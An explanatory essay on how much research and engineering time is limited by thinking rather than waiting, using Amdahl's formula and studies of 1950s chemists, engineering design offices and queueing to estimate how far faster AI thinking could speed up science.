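# Measuring how much of research and engineering work is limited by thinking

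## What a thought-bound share is, and four ways to define it

Research and engineering take time partly because people have to think and partly because they have to wait. A chemist plans a synthesis, mixes the reagents and waits for the reaction to finish. An engineer designs a part in a week and waits two months for the supplier to deliver it. If everyone on a project like this could think ten times faster and nothing else changed, how much sooner the project finished would depend on how much of its time goes on thinking. People in several fields have measured that amount, or something close to it, since the late 1950s.

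Guesses about the thought-bound share differ widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues nearly the opposite, that slow physical, institutional and human processes, such as hiring, visas and peer review, set the pace of research. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both extremes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and expects the answer to vary by task and field.

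Thought-bound work, such as choosing what to test or making sense of a result, would take less time if the people or machines doing it thought faster. How long world-bound work takes depends on something outside the thinker, such as a reaction, a training run, a delivery or a safety test. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, puts software engineering close to the thought-bound end, because "doing" there is mostly "deciding". Drug discovery is near the other end, because clinical trials would take years even if an AI system designed the perfect drug in seconds.

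The boundary between thought-bound and world-bound work doesn't neatly follow the one between desk and laboratory. Setting up an experiment by hand counts as world-bound here, because its speed depends on manual work. But a lot of what looks like desk work is waiting. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) classes publication as a cognitive task, yet it cites one study in which peer review took 17 weeks and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each review. Reviewers who thought ten times faster would save about five and a half hours, but the rest of the 17 weeks would remain unless journals changed how they work.

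People now mostly ask the question about AI. The simplest case to consider is a system that reasons about as well as a human researcher but faster, because only speed differs. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, describes such a "speed superintelligence" and adds that the outside world would seem very slow to it. In 2024 Amodei put the speed at which AI models read and write at 10 to 100 times the human rate. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) bases one of its milestones on a system that does the best human AI researcher's job 30 times faster. Faster thinking doesn't make cells divide sooner, so a forecast of what such a system could do for research needs an estimate of how much of the work is thought-bound.

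### Amdahl's formula

The arithmetic comes from computer design. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that running many processors in parallel would not make computers vastly faster. About 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs went on data housekeeping, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. Amdahl thought designers might halve this work but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. The remaining housekeeping would limit any machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate, however many processors it had.

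Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries the name is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If the original duration is 1 and a share p of it becomes s times faster, that share shrinks to p/s while the remaining 1 − p stays the same. The new duration is p/s + (1 − p), so the speed-up is 1/(p/s + 1 − p). As s grows without limit, p/s goes to zero and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

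Duraisamy applies this to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, using shares picked for illustration. The ceiling on overall speedup would be 10 if AI could speed up 90 per cent of the work in pure mathematics, and about 1.4 if it could speed up 30 per cent of the work in commercial aviation. p is the number worth measuring because, past a certain point, raising s hardly matters. Tenfold faster thinking removes nine tenths of the thinking time whatever p is, so going from tenfold to a thousandfold can only reduce the remaining tenth.

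The formula assumes that the same steps still happen and that none of them overlap. It also needs a p from before the speed-up, because p changes afterwards. Hebenstreit and colleagues show how much it can change with an invented 36-month biomedical project, in which 3 months, or 8 per cent of the total, are biological time that nothing can compress. If the cognitive work becomes 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, and the same 3 months make up 83 per cent of it.

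### Three time shares from one project

Much of the spread in published values of p comes from people dividing by different totals. An invented project makes this easy to see. It has three rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before. In every round a scientist spends 4 days designing an experiment and 2 days setting it up by hand, leaves the samples to incubate for 14 days, and then spends 1 day analysing the outcome. Design and analysis are the thinking. A round takes 21 days and the project takes 63. (The scientist does not get weekends.)

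The labour-time share is the fraction of working hours that people spend on thinking tasks. Time diaries and workplace observation can measure it; observers of industrial chemists in 1958 recorded 6 per cent. The scientist works 7 days in each round and thinks for 5 of them, a share of 71 per cent. By Amdahl's formula, the scientist's output could then rise at most 3.5-fold. If thinking were instant, each round would need only 2 days of the scientist's labour, so one person with enough incubators could run 3.5 times as many projects, though each project would still take weeks.

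Estimating the finishing date requires the elapsed-time share, the fraction of a project's calendar time during which the project is waiting for thinking. Here it is 5 days of 21, or 24 per cent, which puts the ceiling on the speedup at 1.31. To answer the opening question, tenfold faster thinking would shorten this project from 63 days to 49.5. Blekhman uses a share of this type and supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation take 5 per cent of a project's timeline. Making both 100 times faster would then speed up the project by about 5 per cent.

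Even the elapsed-time share can be too high, because people can do some of their thinking while they wait. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path, and its length fixes the earliest possible finish. A task off that path has slack, meaning it can run late by some amount without delaying the whole project. Suppose 2 of the 4 design days do not depend on the previous result, and the scientist does them while the previous incubation runs. A round now adds 19 days to the schedule instead of 21, and only 3 of those are thinking. The critical-path share, the fraction of the critical path made up of thinking that cannot be done while waiting, is 16 per cent, and the ceiling is 1.19. (These figures are for a round in mid-project. The opening round has no earlier incubation to use, so the three rounds together take 59 days and the share over all of them is nearer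 19 per cent.)

| Quantity | Thinking days | Total days | Share | Speed-up with tenfold faster thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-time share | 5 | 7 | 71% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Elapsed-time share | 5 | 21 | 24% | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| Critical-path share | 3 | 19 | 16% | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Mixing up the definitions can lead to wrong predictions. Someone who used the 71 per cent from a time diary to predict the finishing date would conclude that very fast thinkers could complete the project in 18 days, when the incubations alone take 42.

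### Output elasticity

Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists ask about the returns to labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory that has run out of incubators may gain little from more thought. Output elasticity measures this as the percentage rise in output from a one per cent rise in one input, with the others held fixed. It can be estimated without timing anyone's work, by looking at how output changed when the inputs changed. Economists have tried to compare the contributions of researchers' work and computing power at AI companies in this way.

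For small changes, the two approaches can give the same result. In the invented project without overlapping tasks, thinking 1 per cent faster makes the project about 0.24 per cent faster, so the elasticity equals the elapsed-time share. For large changes, the results differ. If the elasticity stayed at 0.24 however fast the thinking became, tenfold faster thinking would speed up the project by a factor of 10 to the power 0.24, or about 1.7, and hundredfold faster thinking by about 3, with no upper limit. Amdahl's formula gives 1.27 and 1.31. The results differ because a constant elasticity assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of something else, while Amdahl's formula assumes that it never can. Which assumption is closer to the truth for AI research is an open empirical question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the computing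 power used for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, so that a shortage of it would hold back progress however much labour there was.

An elasticity estimated from head counts has a further limitation, because adding thinkers doesn't have the same effect as speeding them up. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

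### Serial depth

Serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another because each needs the last one's result. It is a count, where the time shares are fractions, and none of them reveals it. Counting each round as a step, the invented project has a serial depth of 3, and its duration in days is

3 × (16 + 5/s)

where 16 is the world-bound time in each round, 5 is the thinking and s is the speed of thought. However large s becomes, the project takes at least 48 days.

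If the three experiments were independent, a laboratory with enough staff and incubators could run them side by side and finish the project in 21 days, a third of the time. The labour-time share would still be 71 per cent and the elapsed-time share 24 per cent, but the depth would fall from 3 to 1.

Amodei uses this idea to estimate what AI could do for biology. He predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical of 100 years in one, because experiments take a certain amount of time and researchers have to repeat them some irreducible number of times. Serial depth also limits what a large number of AI copies can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that extra computing power can speed up a digital system's thinking either by running each step faster or by running more steps in parallel. Parallel copies help a lot when many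 experiments can run at once, but much less when each experiment has to wait for the one before it.

### Better thinking and fewer rounds

All of the time shares are calculated by keeping the steps the same and speeding up the thinking. But people who think better may choose different steps. Suppose a better design for the first experiment settles what would otherwise have taken two rounds. The project then takes 42 days instead of 63, a speed-up of 1.5, which is more than infinitely fast thinking could achieve with the original three rounds. Amodei mentions in a footnote that learning more from a first round of experiments can help the second narrow in on the key questions.

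Thought can also shorten the waiting. An assay that needs 7 days of incubation instead of 14 would cut the project to the same 42 days without dropping any of the three rounds. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the Human Genome Project as a real example. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and the teams mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using improved methods and equipment.

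How much weight this deserves is a live dispute. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the AI 2027 scenario, to which the *Takeoff Forecast* belongs, and quotes the scenario's defence on exactly this point. Say that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up. Amdahl's formula then gives a ceiling of 2, but progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. The critic replies that AI research consists of a great many different activities, and that good choices in one will not make up for every bottleneck in the others. (In the comments the critic granted that the Amdahl objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the forecast's milestones.)

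The defence seems right on the arithmetic. The ceiling applies to doing the same steps faster, and choosing better experiments changes the steps. That raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If perfect judgement cut the invented project to a single round and the thinking took no time, 16 days of set-up and incubation would remain, for a speed-up of just under 4 times. Going beyond that would require a faster assay or a way to do without the experiment.

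Speed and quality are not fully separate either. A scientist who thinks ten times faster can do 140 days' worth of thinking during a 14-day incubation, and might work out how to skip the next round. Enough thought can replace that round if its result follows from what the scientist already knows, but somebody has to run the incubation if the result is a fact about the cells that nobody has yet observed.

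## Industrial chemists observed at random moments, 1958

The labour-time share is the simplest of the three to measure, because an observer can see what a person is doing far more easily than what is holding up a project. Halbert and Ackoff (1959), in *An Operations Research Study of the Dissemination of Scientific Information*, measured something close to it among American industrial chemists. Their team at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland organised the observations between July and October 1957 and presented preliminary results at a conference in Washington in November 1958. On average, the chemists spent 6.0 per cent of their time at work thinking or planning alone.

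Halbert and Ackoff set out to study the distribution of scientific literature, not thought. The National Science Foundation had asked whether operations research, the scientific study of how organisations run, could help with it. Ideally, the study would show whether a given sum raised scientific productivity most when spent on more abstracts, on reviews or on better catalogues. But the team doubted that it could find an acceptable measure of productivity in the time available. It used the time scientists have for research instead, because observers could measure that objectively and more of it would presumably lead to more science. Halbert and Ackoff made no assumption about how much more, and doubling the time might not double the output.

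Mortimer Taube, a specialist in information retrieval, attacked this choice at the conference. According to the National Academies' *Summary of Discussion*, he said that if time were all that mattered, the best policy would be to abolish publications so that scientists could spend all day in the laboratory. Halbert replied that reading, discussion and solitary thought were all productive, and that the aim was to free time for scientists to use as they saw fit. Taube had a point about productivity, since measuring only time counts an hour that yields a good idea the same as an hour that yields nothing. This matters less for a thought-bound share, because Amdahl's formula uses durations, not the value of what people produced in them.

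The original purpose did shape the categories, though. Observers had fifteen codes for different kinds of scientific communication and only one for thinking.

### How the team sampled chemists and moments

The team ranked 150 metropolitan areas by number of chemists and drew a systematic sample of ten, in which New York appeared twice. In each area, it picked names at random from the American Chemical Society's roster and approached their employers, leaving out any with fewer than five chemists. Four companies refused. The final industrial sample had 1,305 chemists at 42 companies, in 50 working groups of 5 to 111 chemists. Ackoff told the conference that the results could support some generalisations about a population of 55,000 chemists.

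The Case team trained local staff as observers, most of them professional chemists from the group they observed. Each observer walked round once every morning and once every afternoon for nine consecutive working days, at times the team had set in advance, and recorded what each chemist was doing when first seen. The category "Thinking or planning alone" covered designing an experiment, sketching an apparatus for one's own use, writing notes to oneself, or sitting and thinking about a scientific matter.

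Halbert and Ackoff called this form of work sampling the "ratio delay" method. If a chemist spends a fraction p of the day on some activity, a randomly chosen moment has a probability p of falling within it, so the fraction of observations that show the activity estimates the fraction of time it takes. For example, about 1,080 observations of solitary thought out of 18,000 would give 6.0 per cent. The method doesn't require anyone to time activities or remember how they spent their day.

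Observing 1,305 chemists 18 times each should have produced 23,490 observations, but the analysis uses about 18,000. Most of the missing observations must be from times when the observer could not find the chemist, or when the chemist was ill, travelling or on holiday. The percentages therefore describe only the time when chemists were available to be observed, which was roughly three quarters of the total.

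### How precise the 6 per cent is

If all the observations were independent, the standard error of the estimate would be

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 18,000) ≈ 0.0018

or about 0.2 percentage points. The same formula gives an error of 5.6 points for one chemist seen 18 times, so the method reveals very little about individuals and a good deal about the whole sample.

The observations were not independent, however. When an observer finds five chemists in one discussion, the form gets five marks for a single event. Halbert and Ackoff tested for this in ten of the groups, by checking whether the mix of activities varied between the 18 rounds by more than chance would explain. Their measure of variation, the chi-square statistic, should have averaged about 85 if each chemist's activity had been independent of the others'. It averaged 119, or 1.4 times as much. Applied to the 6 per cent figure,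 that would raise the error by a factor of √1.4, to about 0.21 points. (Solitary thought is probably less affected than this, since coffee breaks and other social time contributed heavily to the excess.)

Sampling whole groups adds a larger error. Chemists who share an employer, a project and a set of instruments are likely to divide their days in similar ways, so observing 26 chemists from one group gives less information than observing 26 from different companies. The size of this error depends on how much the true shares differed between groups, and Halbert and Ackoff give only the lowest and highest values. Suppose the true shares had a standard deviation of 4 points between groups. The average over 50 groups would then have an error of 4/√50, or about 0.6 points, and observing the same groups more often would not reduce it. On that assumption, the true average probably lies between 5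 and 7 per cent.

### What the chemists were doing

The table's lowest and highest values come from splitting each group's observations into the first nine rounds and the last nine, which gave 100 half-groups.

| Activity | Average (%) | Lowest to highest half-group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific communication | 33.4 | 15.7 to 61.4 |
| Equipment use | 23.4 | 0 to 70.1 |
| Business communication | 10.4 | 0.8 to 40.0 |
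| Personal and social | 9.8 | 0 to 33.6 |
| Data treatment | 6.4 | 0 to 31.6 |
| Equipment set-up and maintenance | 6.2 | 0 to 25.9 |
| Thinking or planning alone | 6.0 | 0 to 25.6 |
| Miscellaneous | 4.4 | 0 to 13.6 |

The chemists spent 44 per cent of the day on communication and 36 per cent on equipment and data combined. Halbert and Ackoff concluded that the usual picture of a chemist in a white smock pouring chemicals into test tubes was distorted.

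The ranges are partly noise. In a group of five chemists, half of the rounds yield at most 45 observations, so ten or eleven sightings of somebody thinking could produce the maximum of 25.6 per cent. Still, if the true share in such a group were 6 per cent and the sightings were independent, fewer than one in a thousand such sets of observations would include that many. So some groups probably did think alone much more than others. Only 16 of the 50 groups were above the average for this activity, which suggests that a minority of groups with high shares pulled the average up.

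### From 6 to 56 per cent

Solitary thought is a much narrower category than thought-bound work. "Data treatment" meant calculating averages, working through formulae and drawing graphs, mostly work that a faster thinker would finish sooner. "Scientific communication" included reading, writing, discussion and "working out material", which meant trying to understand something one had read or heard. The form therefore counted a chemist at a blackboard as communicating when checking whether a published reaction would really work, but as thinking when working on an original idea.

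Adding these categories one at a time gives four values for the labour-time share, each with its own ceiling from Amdahl's formula.

| What counts as thought-bound | Share | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking or planning alone | 6.0% | 1.06 |
| … and data treatment | 12.4% | 1.14 |
| … and scientific communication | 45.8% | 1.85 |
| … and business communication | 56.2% | 2.28 |

The estimate depends mostly on whether to include communication, which in turn depends on who is thinking faster. Written communication took 14.3 per cent of the chemists' time, and a single fast chemist could get through most of it sooner. Discussion took another 10.3 per cent and other talk 9.2, and neither would go much faster unless the other people sped up too. For one fast chemist among ordinary colleagues, solitary thought, data treatment and written communication add up to 26.7 per cent, which limits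 the overall speedup to a factor of 1.36. If everybody thought faster, 45.8 per cent would be a better estimate, although people can speak only so fast. Business communication, which included discussing prices, office space and holiday schedules, would also take less time, but most of it isn't research.

The 6.0 per cent figure is the most likely to mislead. It measures how often chemists were visibly thinking alone, without reading. A forecast based on it would leave out time spent reading papers or arguing over results, though faster thinking could help with those too.

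The ceilings assume that a chemist who saves time on one activity spreads it over the rest in the usual proportions. Halbert and Ackoff tested whether groups that spent more time than average on one activity spent proportionally less on the others. They had found no strong departures from proportionality when they wrote, although groups that communicated more used their equipment even less than a proportional cut would predict. Comparing different groups is weak evidence about what one group would do with extra time, but it gives no reason to reject the assumption.

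### What an observer cannot see

A chemist can plan the next experiment while titrating a solution, but the observer would record only equipment use. If chemists were thinking about their research during half of the 29.6 per cent of their time that they spent on equipment, the share of the day with some thought in it would rise from 6.0 to 20.8 per cent. The share limited by thinking would hardly change, because a titration takes the same time however fast the chemist thinks. It would rise only if the chemist had to stop equipment work to decide something, such as how to adjust an instrument after an odd reading, and the observers had no code for such pauses.

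Thinking at home is a more serious omission, because the team sampled only normal working hours in a five-day week. Six per cent of a 40-hour week is 2.4 hours, so two more hours of thinking on evenings and weekends would raise the share to 4.4 hours in 42, or 10.5 per cent. How much the chemists of 1957 worked outside office hours is unknown. In a more recent survey, *Advancing science or advancing careers*, almost 80 per cent of full-time researchers reported working more than 40 hours a week.

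The instructions put waiting under "none of these", along with walking in the halls and tidying a desk, and the whole category came to 4.4 per cent. This figure leaves out time when a reaction was running but the chemist was at home overnight, or was perhaps reading a journal in the afternoon, which counted as scientific communication. It therefore can't show that industrial chemistry involved little waiting. The observers followed people and had no way to record when a project was idle. Finding the elapsed-time share would require following the jobs as well, as later researchers did in engineering offices.

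People who know that someone is watching may also behave differently. Törnudd's paper for the same conference, *Study on the Use of Scientific Literature and Reference Services*, lists this as a weakness of observational studies. A chemist staring out of a window might well pick up a pencil when a colleague came round with a form. Halbert and Ackoff looked for a trend over the nine days in ten of the groups and found none, which they took as evidence that the observers had been properly trained. The lack of a trend also gives no sign that the chemists relaxed as they got used to the visits, though they could have behaved differently from usual on all nine days.

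Törnudd reports that questionnaire and interview answers matched direct observation poorly, and that the librarian Ralph Shaw had found that diaries might be just as unreliable. At the conference, the statistician John Tukey complained that the Case team had watched scientists without asking what they thought about things. Ackoff replied that observation gives very different and more reliable data about behaviour than asking people. That seems right for most of the categories in the table, but thinking is the one category that the chemist can judge better than the observer.

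### Random alarms and surveys of academic scientists

The Case group later had scientists observe themselves. Martin (1962), in *The Use of Random Alarm Devices in Studying Scientists' Reading Behavior*, describes a device that chemists and physicists carried, which sounded at random times to signal an observation. This keeps the main advantage of work sampling, which is that nobody has to recall a whole week. It also works in places where no observer makes rounds, such as a library or a train. In principle, a scientist who hears the alarm during a titration can also report what they were thinking about, which a colleague could not have seen.

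Martin and Ackoff (1963), in *The Dissemination and Use of Recorded Scientific Information*, brought together two field studies of about 2,200 chemists and physicists. The studies examined how scientists spend their time and how their employers' characteristics affected this, with an emphasis on communication, including which journals the scientists read, which parts they read, and for what purpose. Including physicists made the work broader than the 1957 study, but it was still research about journals, and its design was better suited to questions about reading than about thinking.

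Recent large surveys of scientists' hours have mostly been designed to measure paperwork. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American research institutions and federal agencies that tries to reduce administrative work, surveyed university scientists in 2005 and 2012. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) analyses usable answers from 13,453 principal investigators, the scientists in charge of federally funded projects, who were about 26 per cent of those invited. The investigators estimated that they spent 49.8 per cent of their working time on research, 20.1 per cent on teaching and 30.1 per cent on service of various kinds.

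The investigators then divided up the time they spent on federally funded research:

| Activity | Share of time on federal projects |
|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% |
| Preparing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration before an award | 5.7% |
| Administration after an award | 13.6% |
| Preparing reports | 7.6% |

About 42 per cent was spent meeting requirements, the same as in 2005. The figure has changed little since, and *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (Nichols, Pritt and Helman, 2025) puts it at 44 per cent. All of these are people's own estimates, and investigators who resent paperwork may have been more eager than others to fill in a survey about it. Studies of AI researchers that rely on self-report face a similar difficulty.

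Schneider and colleagues' "active research" includes reading the literature, designing studies, running experiments, analysing data and writing up, which correspond roughly to five of the Case categories. Those five took 75.4 per cent of the industrial chemists' time in 1957. If all of an investigator's projects carry as much administration as the federal ones, active research takes 57.7 per cent of 49.8 per cent, or about 29 per cent of working time. The two shares are not directly comparable, so they don't show that scientists lost more than half of their research time in 55 years. The chemists worked in industry and mostly had no classes to teach, while the investigators were largely professors, about half of them full professors. Colleagues observed the chemists, and the investigators estimated their own time. The 1957 category of scientific communication also included technical memos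 and reports, some of which an investigator today would class as a requirement.

The 57.7 per cent cannot serve as a thought-bound share either, because it combines designing an experiment with running it, and the share has to separate the two. The other 42 per cent does not measure world-bound work, because it includes both waiting for an ethics board to approve a protocol, which is world-bound, and writing the protocol, which a faster thinker would finish sooner. Schneider and colleagues accept that parts of proposal writing may contribute to the research. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* gives some idea of how much. Its survey respondents spent 14 per cent of their application time on background reading and preliminary data analysis, 14 per cent on developing the research design, 30 per cent on the case for support, and 9 per cent on budgets and internal sign-off.

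Computers now do most of the arithmetic and graph-drawing that the observers in 1957 recorded as data treatment, one of the thought-bound activities. Data treatment took 6.4 per cent of a chemist's time, so making it instant would have raised output by only about 7 per cent if chemists had kept doing the same analyses. Reading and writing took up much more of the day, and scientists have begun to use AI for both. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Message counts don't show how many hours the scientists saved or how they used that time.

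## Engineering design offices: busy engineers and waiting jobs

Some researchers studying engineering design have tracked engineers, much as the Case team tracked chemists, and others have tracked the jobs on engineers' desks. Design engineers in one study spent 63 per cent of their time on technical work. In aerospace offices, the typical job spent 62 per cent of its time with nobody working on it. Both figures could be true of the same office, because an engineer with several jobs can work on only one at a time.

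### Asking engineers at random moments

Robinson (2005), in *The Development and Piloting of a Novel Methodology*, describes a work-sampling study in which engineers recorded their own work. Ten junior designers at the engine maker Rolls-Royce carried handheld computers for five working days. An alarm was supposed to go off at a random moment in every hour. The designer then entered what the activity was, what it concerned, who else was involved, what software was being used, and which step of the engineering process it belonged to, such as "creating solutions" or "understanding results".

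Robinson chose self-recording partly to capture thinking that observers miss, but the first screen had no option for thinking, so a designer puzzling over a drawing presumably chose "solo technical work".

| Activity | Prompts | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Solo technical work | 81 | 37.9% |
| Unplanned discussion | 52 | 24.3% |
| Planned meetings | 43 | 20.1% |
| Other, including administration and breaks | 19 | 8.9% |
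| Writing reports and presentations | 9 | 4.2% |
| Solo search for technical information | 6 | 2.8% |
| Management | 4 | 1.9% |

The alarms often failed, so the designers answered only 214 of the 400 planned prompts. Robinson warns that this is too few for meaningful findings. If the prompts were independent, the 95 per cent interval for solo technical work would run from about 31 to 44 per cent. The figure for solo searching is based on only six responses.

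For the full study, Rolls-Royce wanted to measure activities that took as little as 15 minutes of an eight-hour day. Estimating such a small share to within a tenth of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 11,909 prompts. *An empirical analysis of engineers' information behaviors* (Robinson, 2010) reports on 78 design engineers who carried the devices for 20 working days and answered questions once an hour. At eight prompts a day each, the group would receive at most 12,480 prompts. *Work sampling* (Robinson, 2009) presents the same technique as a general way to study jobs.

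A further paper by Robinson, *How design engineers spend their time* (2012), divides working time by whether the task was technical and whether it involved other people:

| | Social | Not social | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 25.0% | 38.0% | 62.9% |
| Not technical | 15.4% | 21.7% | 37.1% |

If only solitary technical work counts as thought-bound, its share of labour time is 38 per cent and Amdahl's formula gives a ceiling of 1.6 on the engineers' output. Including technical work with other people raises the share to 63 per cent and the ceiling to 2.7. Both shares are far above the 6 per cent of the day that industrial chemists visibly spent thinking alone. Part of the gap is real, since design engineers produce drawings and decisions and have no laboratory equipment to look after. But Robinson also classed all engineering desk work as "technical", whereas the Case team coded reading,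 calculating and thinking separately.

However, technical work isn't limited only by thinking. In the pilot, designers spent 52 per cent of their solo technical time creating geometry, nearly always in computer-aided design (CAD) software, and 22 per cent on mathematical analysis. A faster thinker would decide on a shape sooner, but might still have to wait for a simulation to run. Faster thinking would also help with some work that can count as non-technical, such as planning a project or writing a report.

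The categories affect the results at least as much as the recording method does. In a 1993 study that Robinson reviews, Hales observed 27 designers working on a test rig and found that they spent 47 per cent of their time on the recognised steps of the design process. When Hales sorted the same observations into a longer list of activities, design techniques accounted for only 22 per cent.

### A quarter or a half of the day on information

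Two studies give seemingly conflicting figures for the share of time engineers spend on information, with one about twice the other. Allard, Levine and Tenopir (2008), in *Design Engineers and Technical Professionals at Work*, had observers shadow 103 engineers for a day each at four firms in the United States and two in India. The observers worked almost entirely between nine and five and started a new coding sheet every ten minutes. "Information events" took up 25.6 per cent of the recorded minutes. Robinson (2010) gives 55.75 per cent for "information behaviours".

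The two terms cover different activities. In the table, Robinson's column follows the definitions from the Rolls-Royce pilot.

| Activity | Allard and colleagues | Robinson |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing in CAD | Information event | Technical work that creates information |
| Searching the web or a database | Information event | Information behaviour |
| Reading a technical document | Information event | Information behaviour |
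| Talking to a colleague about work | Communication event | Information behaviour |
| Sitting in a meeting | Communication event | Information behaviour |
| Answering an email | Communication event | Information behaviour |

So Robinson's total is larger mainly because it includes conversation, meetings and email. It would be larger still if it included CAD, as the lower figure from Allard and colleagues does. In their study, software accounted for 73 to 92 per cent of the information minutes across the six firms, which leaves 2 to 7 per cent of all recorded time for the internet and reading. Robinson's engineers actively searched for information 14 per cent of the time, and he found no difference between the time they spent searching through people and through other sources. That suggests they spent about 7 per cent of their time searching documents, databases and the web. The two studies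 are fairly close on this narrower question, although Allard and colleagues counted web browsers as software, so their software figure may include some searching.

The average also covers very different offices. Information events took 18.4 per cent of the minutes at a medical-device firm, where engineers often tested products in a laboratory, and 42.2 per cent at a firm developing new software. Managers chose who took part and may have picked their best people, but the engineers don't seem to have been on their best behaviour, since observers saw them checking share prices and cricket scores. The records cover about 5.8 hours per engineer. If the rest of the eight-hour day contained no information events, these events would take up nearer 18 per cent of the whole day.

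Subtracting either figure from 100 does not give the time left for design. Marsh observed 13 designers in 1997 and found that they spent 33 per cent of their time acquiring and passing on information. Marsh suggested that the other 67 per cent was available for design work, but Robinson objects that other activities would probably take some of it. Exchanging information can itself be design work. The engineers in the 2010 study spent relatively less time finding information, and relatively more solving problems and making decisions, when they sought it from colleagues than when they searched elsewhere.

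Much of this time depends on how fast other people work. Robinson's engineers spent substantially more time receiving unrequested information than requested information. A fast thinker could skim this information in an email but would have to sit through a spoken explanation. In *Longitudinal Study of Australian Engineering* (2008), recent graduates estimated that they spent about 60 per cent of their time interacting with other people. That is well above Robinson's 40 per cent for social work, but the graduates' figure includes interaction through written documents.

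### Following a work package

Researchers who follow the job use value-stream mapping, a method from lean production, which manufacturers developed to remove waste from assembly lines. A team picks one process, such as releasing an engineering drawing, and charts every task and handover from start to finish. It records the touch time, when someone is working on the job, and the time the job spends waiting. Dividing touch time by total time gives the fraction of the job's duration in which someone is working on it.

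The Lean Aerospace Initiative, a consortium of the US Air Force and aerospace companies based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adapted the method to engineering. In the *Product Development Value Stream Mapping (PDVSM) Manual*, McManus (2005) reports that engineers who assessed their own time-card hours classed 31 per cent as work that added value to the task, 29 per cent as necessary support, such as setting up, and 40 per cent as pure waste. When researchers tracked work packages instead, they found the packages active for 38 per cent of the time and idle for 62 per cent.

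McManus multiplies these figures together to describe a typical package:

| State of the package | Calculation | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving work that adds value | 38% × 31% | 12% |
| Receiving necessary support work | 38% × 29% | 11% |
| Receiving wasted work | 38% × 40% | 15% |
| Idle | | 62% |

Nobody observed the 12 per cent figure directly. It is based on the assumption that engineers' hours on a tracked package divide up in the same way as their hours in general, and McManus labels the combined picture "notional".

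The evidence for the idle time is stronger. McManus and Millard, in *Value Stream Analysis and Mapping for Product Development*, also attribute most of the time that adds no value to work packages that nobody is working on. Improvement teams at member companies consistently found jobs idle for 75 to 90 per cent of the time, although those teams had deliberately chosen bottlenecks. The Initiative was also promoting a way to reduce waste, which gave it some reason to look for wasteful offices. *Waste in Lean Product Development* (Oehmen and Rebentisch, 2010) later combined the Initiative's research into a guide to the main causes of late and over-budget projects.

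"Value-added" doesn't mean thought-bound. An engineer who repeats a calculation because the first copy went missing is thinking hard and adding nothing. For a thought-bound share, the 38 per cent of active time is more useful than the 12 per cent, because faster thinking would shorten wasted desk work too. If all of the active time were thinking and all of the idle time were world-bound, the elapsed-time share would be 38 per cent and infinitely fast thinking would speed up the job 1.6 times. (The match with Robinson's 38 per cent for solitary technical work is a coincidence.)

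Counting nights and weekends could reduce the share further. If McManus's percentages refer to working hours, a package in an office with a 40-hour week gets attention for about 15 of the 168 hours in a calendar week, or 9 per cent.

### How everyone can be busy while every job waits

Suppose an office has a designer, a stress analyst and a checker. Every job needs two days from each of them in that order, so it needs six days of work in all. A new job arrives every two days, which keeps all three people fully occupied. The office also has a backlog, so each desk always holds four jobs, one in progress and three waiting.

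At each desk, a job waits six days for the three jobs ahead of it and then takes two days of work. That is eight days per desk and 24 days across the three desks. Engineers work on the job for 6 of those 24 days, or 25 per cent of the time. A map of the job would show the 18 days it spends waiting, even though time diaries would show all three engineers constantly at work.

If three people each work on one job at a time and 12 jobs are open, then at any moment 3 jobs are being worked on and 9 are waiting. If everyone is always busy and only one person works on each job at a time, about 2.6 open jobs per engineer would be enough to produce the 38 per cent in McManus's data. Most engineers would probably not consider that a heavy load.

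In the example, jobs arrive at regular intervals and all take the same time, so clearing the backlog once would cut the time from 24 days to 6. Real jobs come in bunches and some are much harder than others, so queues form again. An engineer who has nothing to do on Monday can't save those hours for Thursday, when three jobs arrive together. The busier the engineer is on average, the fewer spare hours they have to clear the backlog.

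Queueing theory puts numbers on this. In the simplest standard model, jobs arrive at random, their lengths vary randomly, and one person handles them in order. If that person is busy for a fraction u of the time, then

average wait = average working time × u / (1 − u)

| Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for a job needing one day of work | Share of the job's time spent being worked on |
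|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day | 50% |
| 80% | 4 days | 20% |
| 90% | 9 days | 10% |
| 95% | 19 days | 5% |

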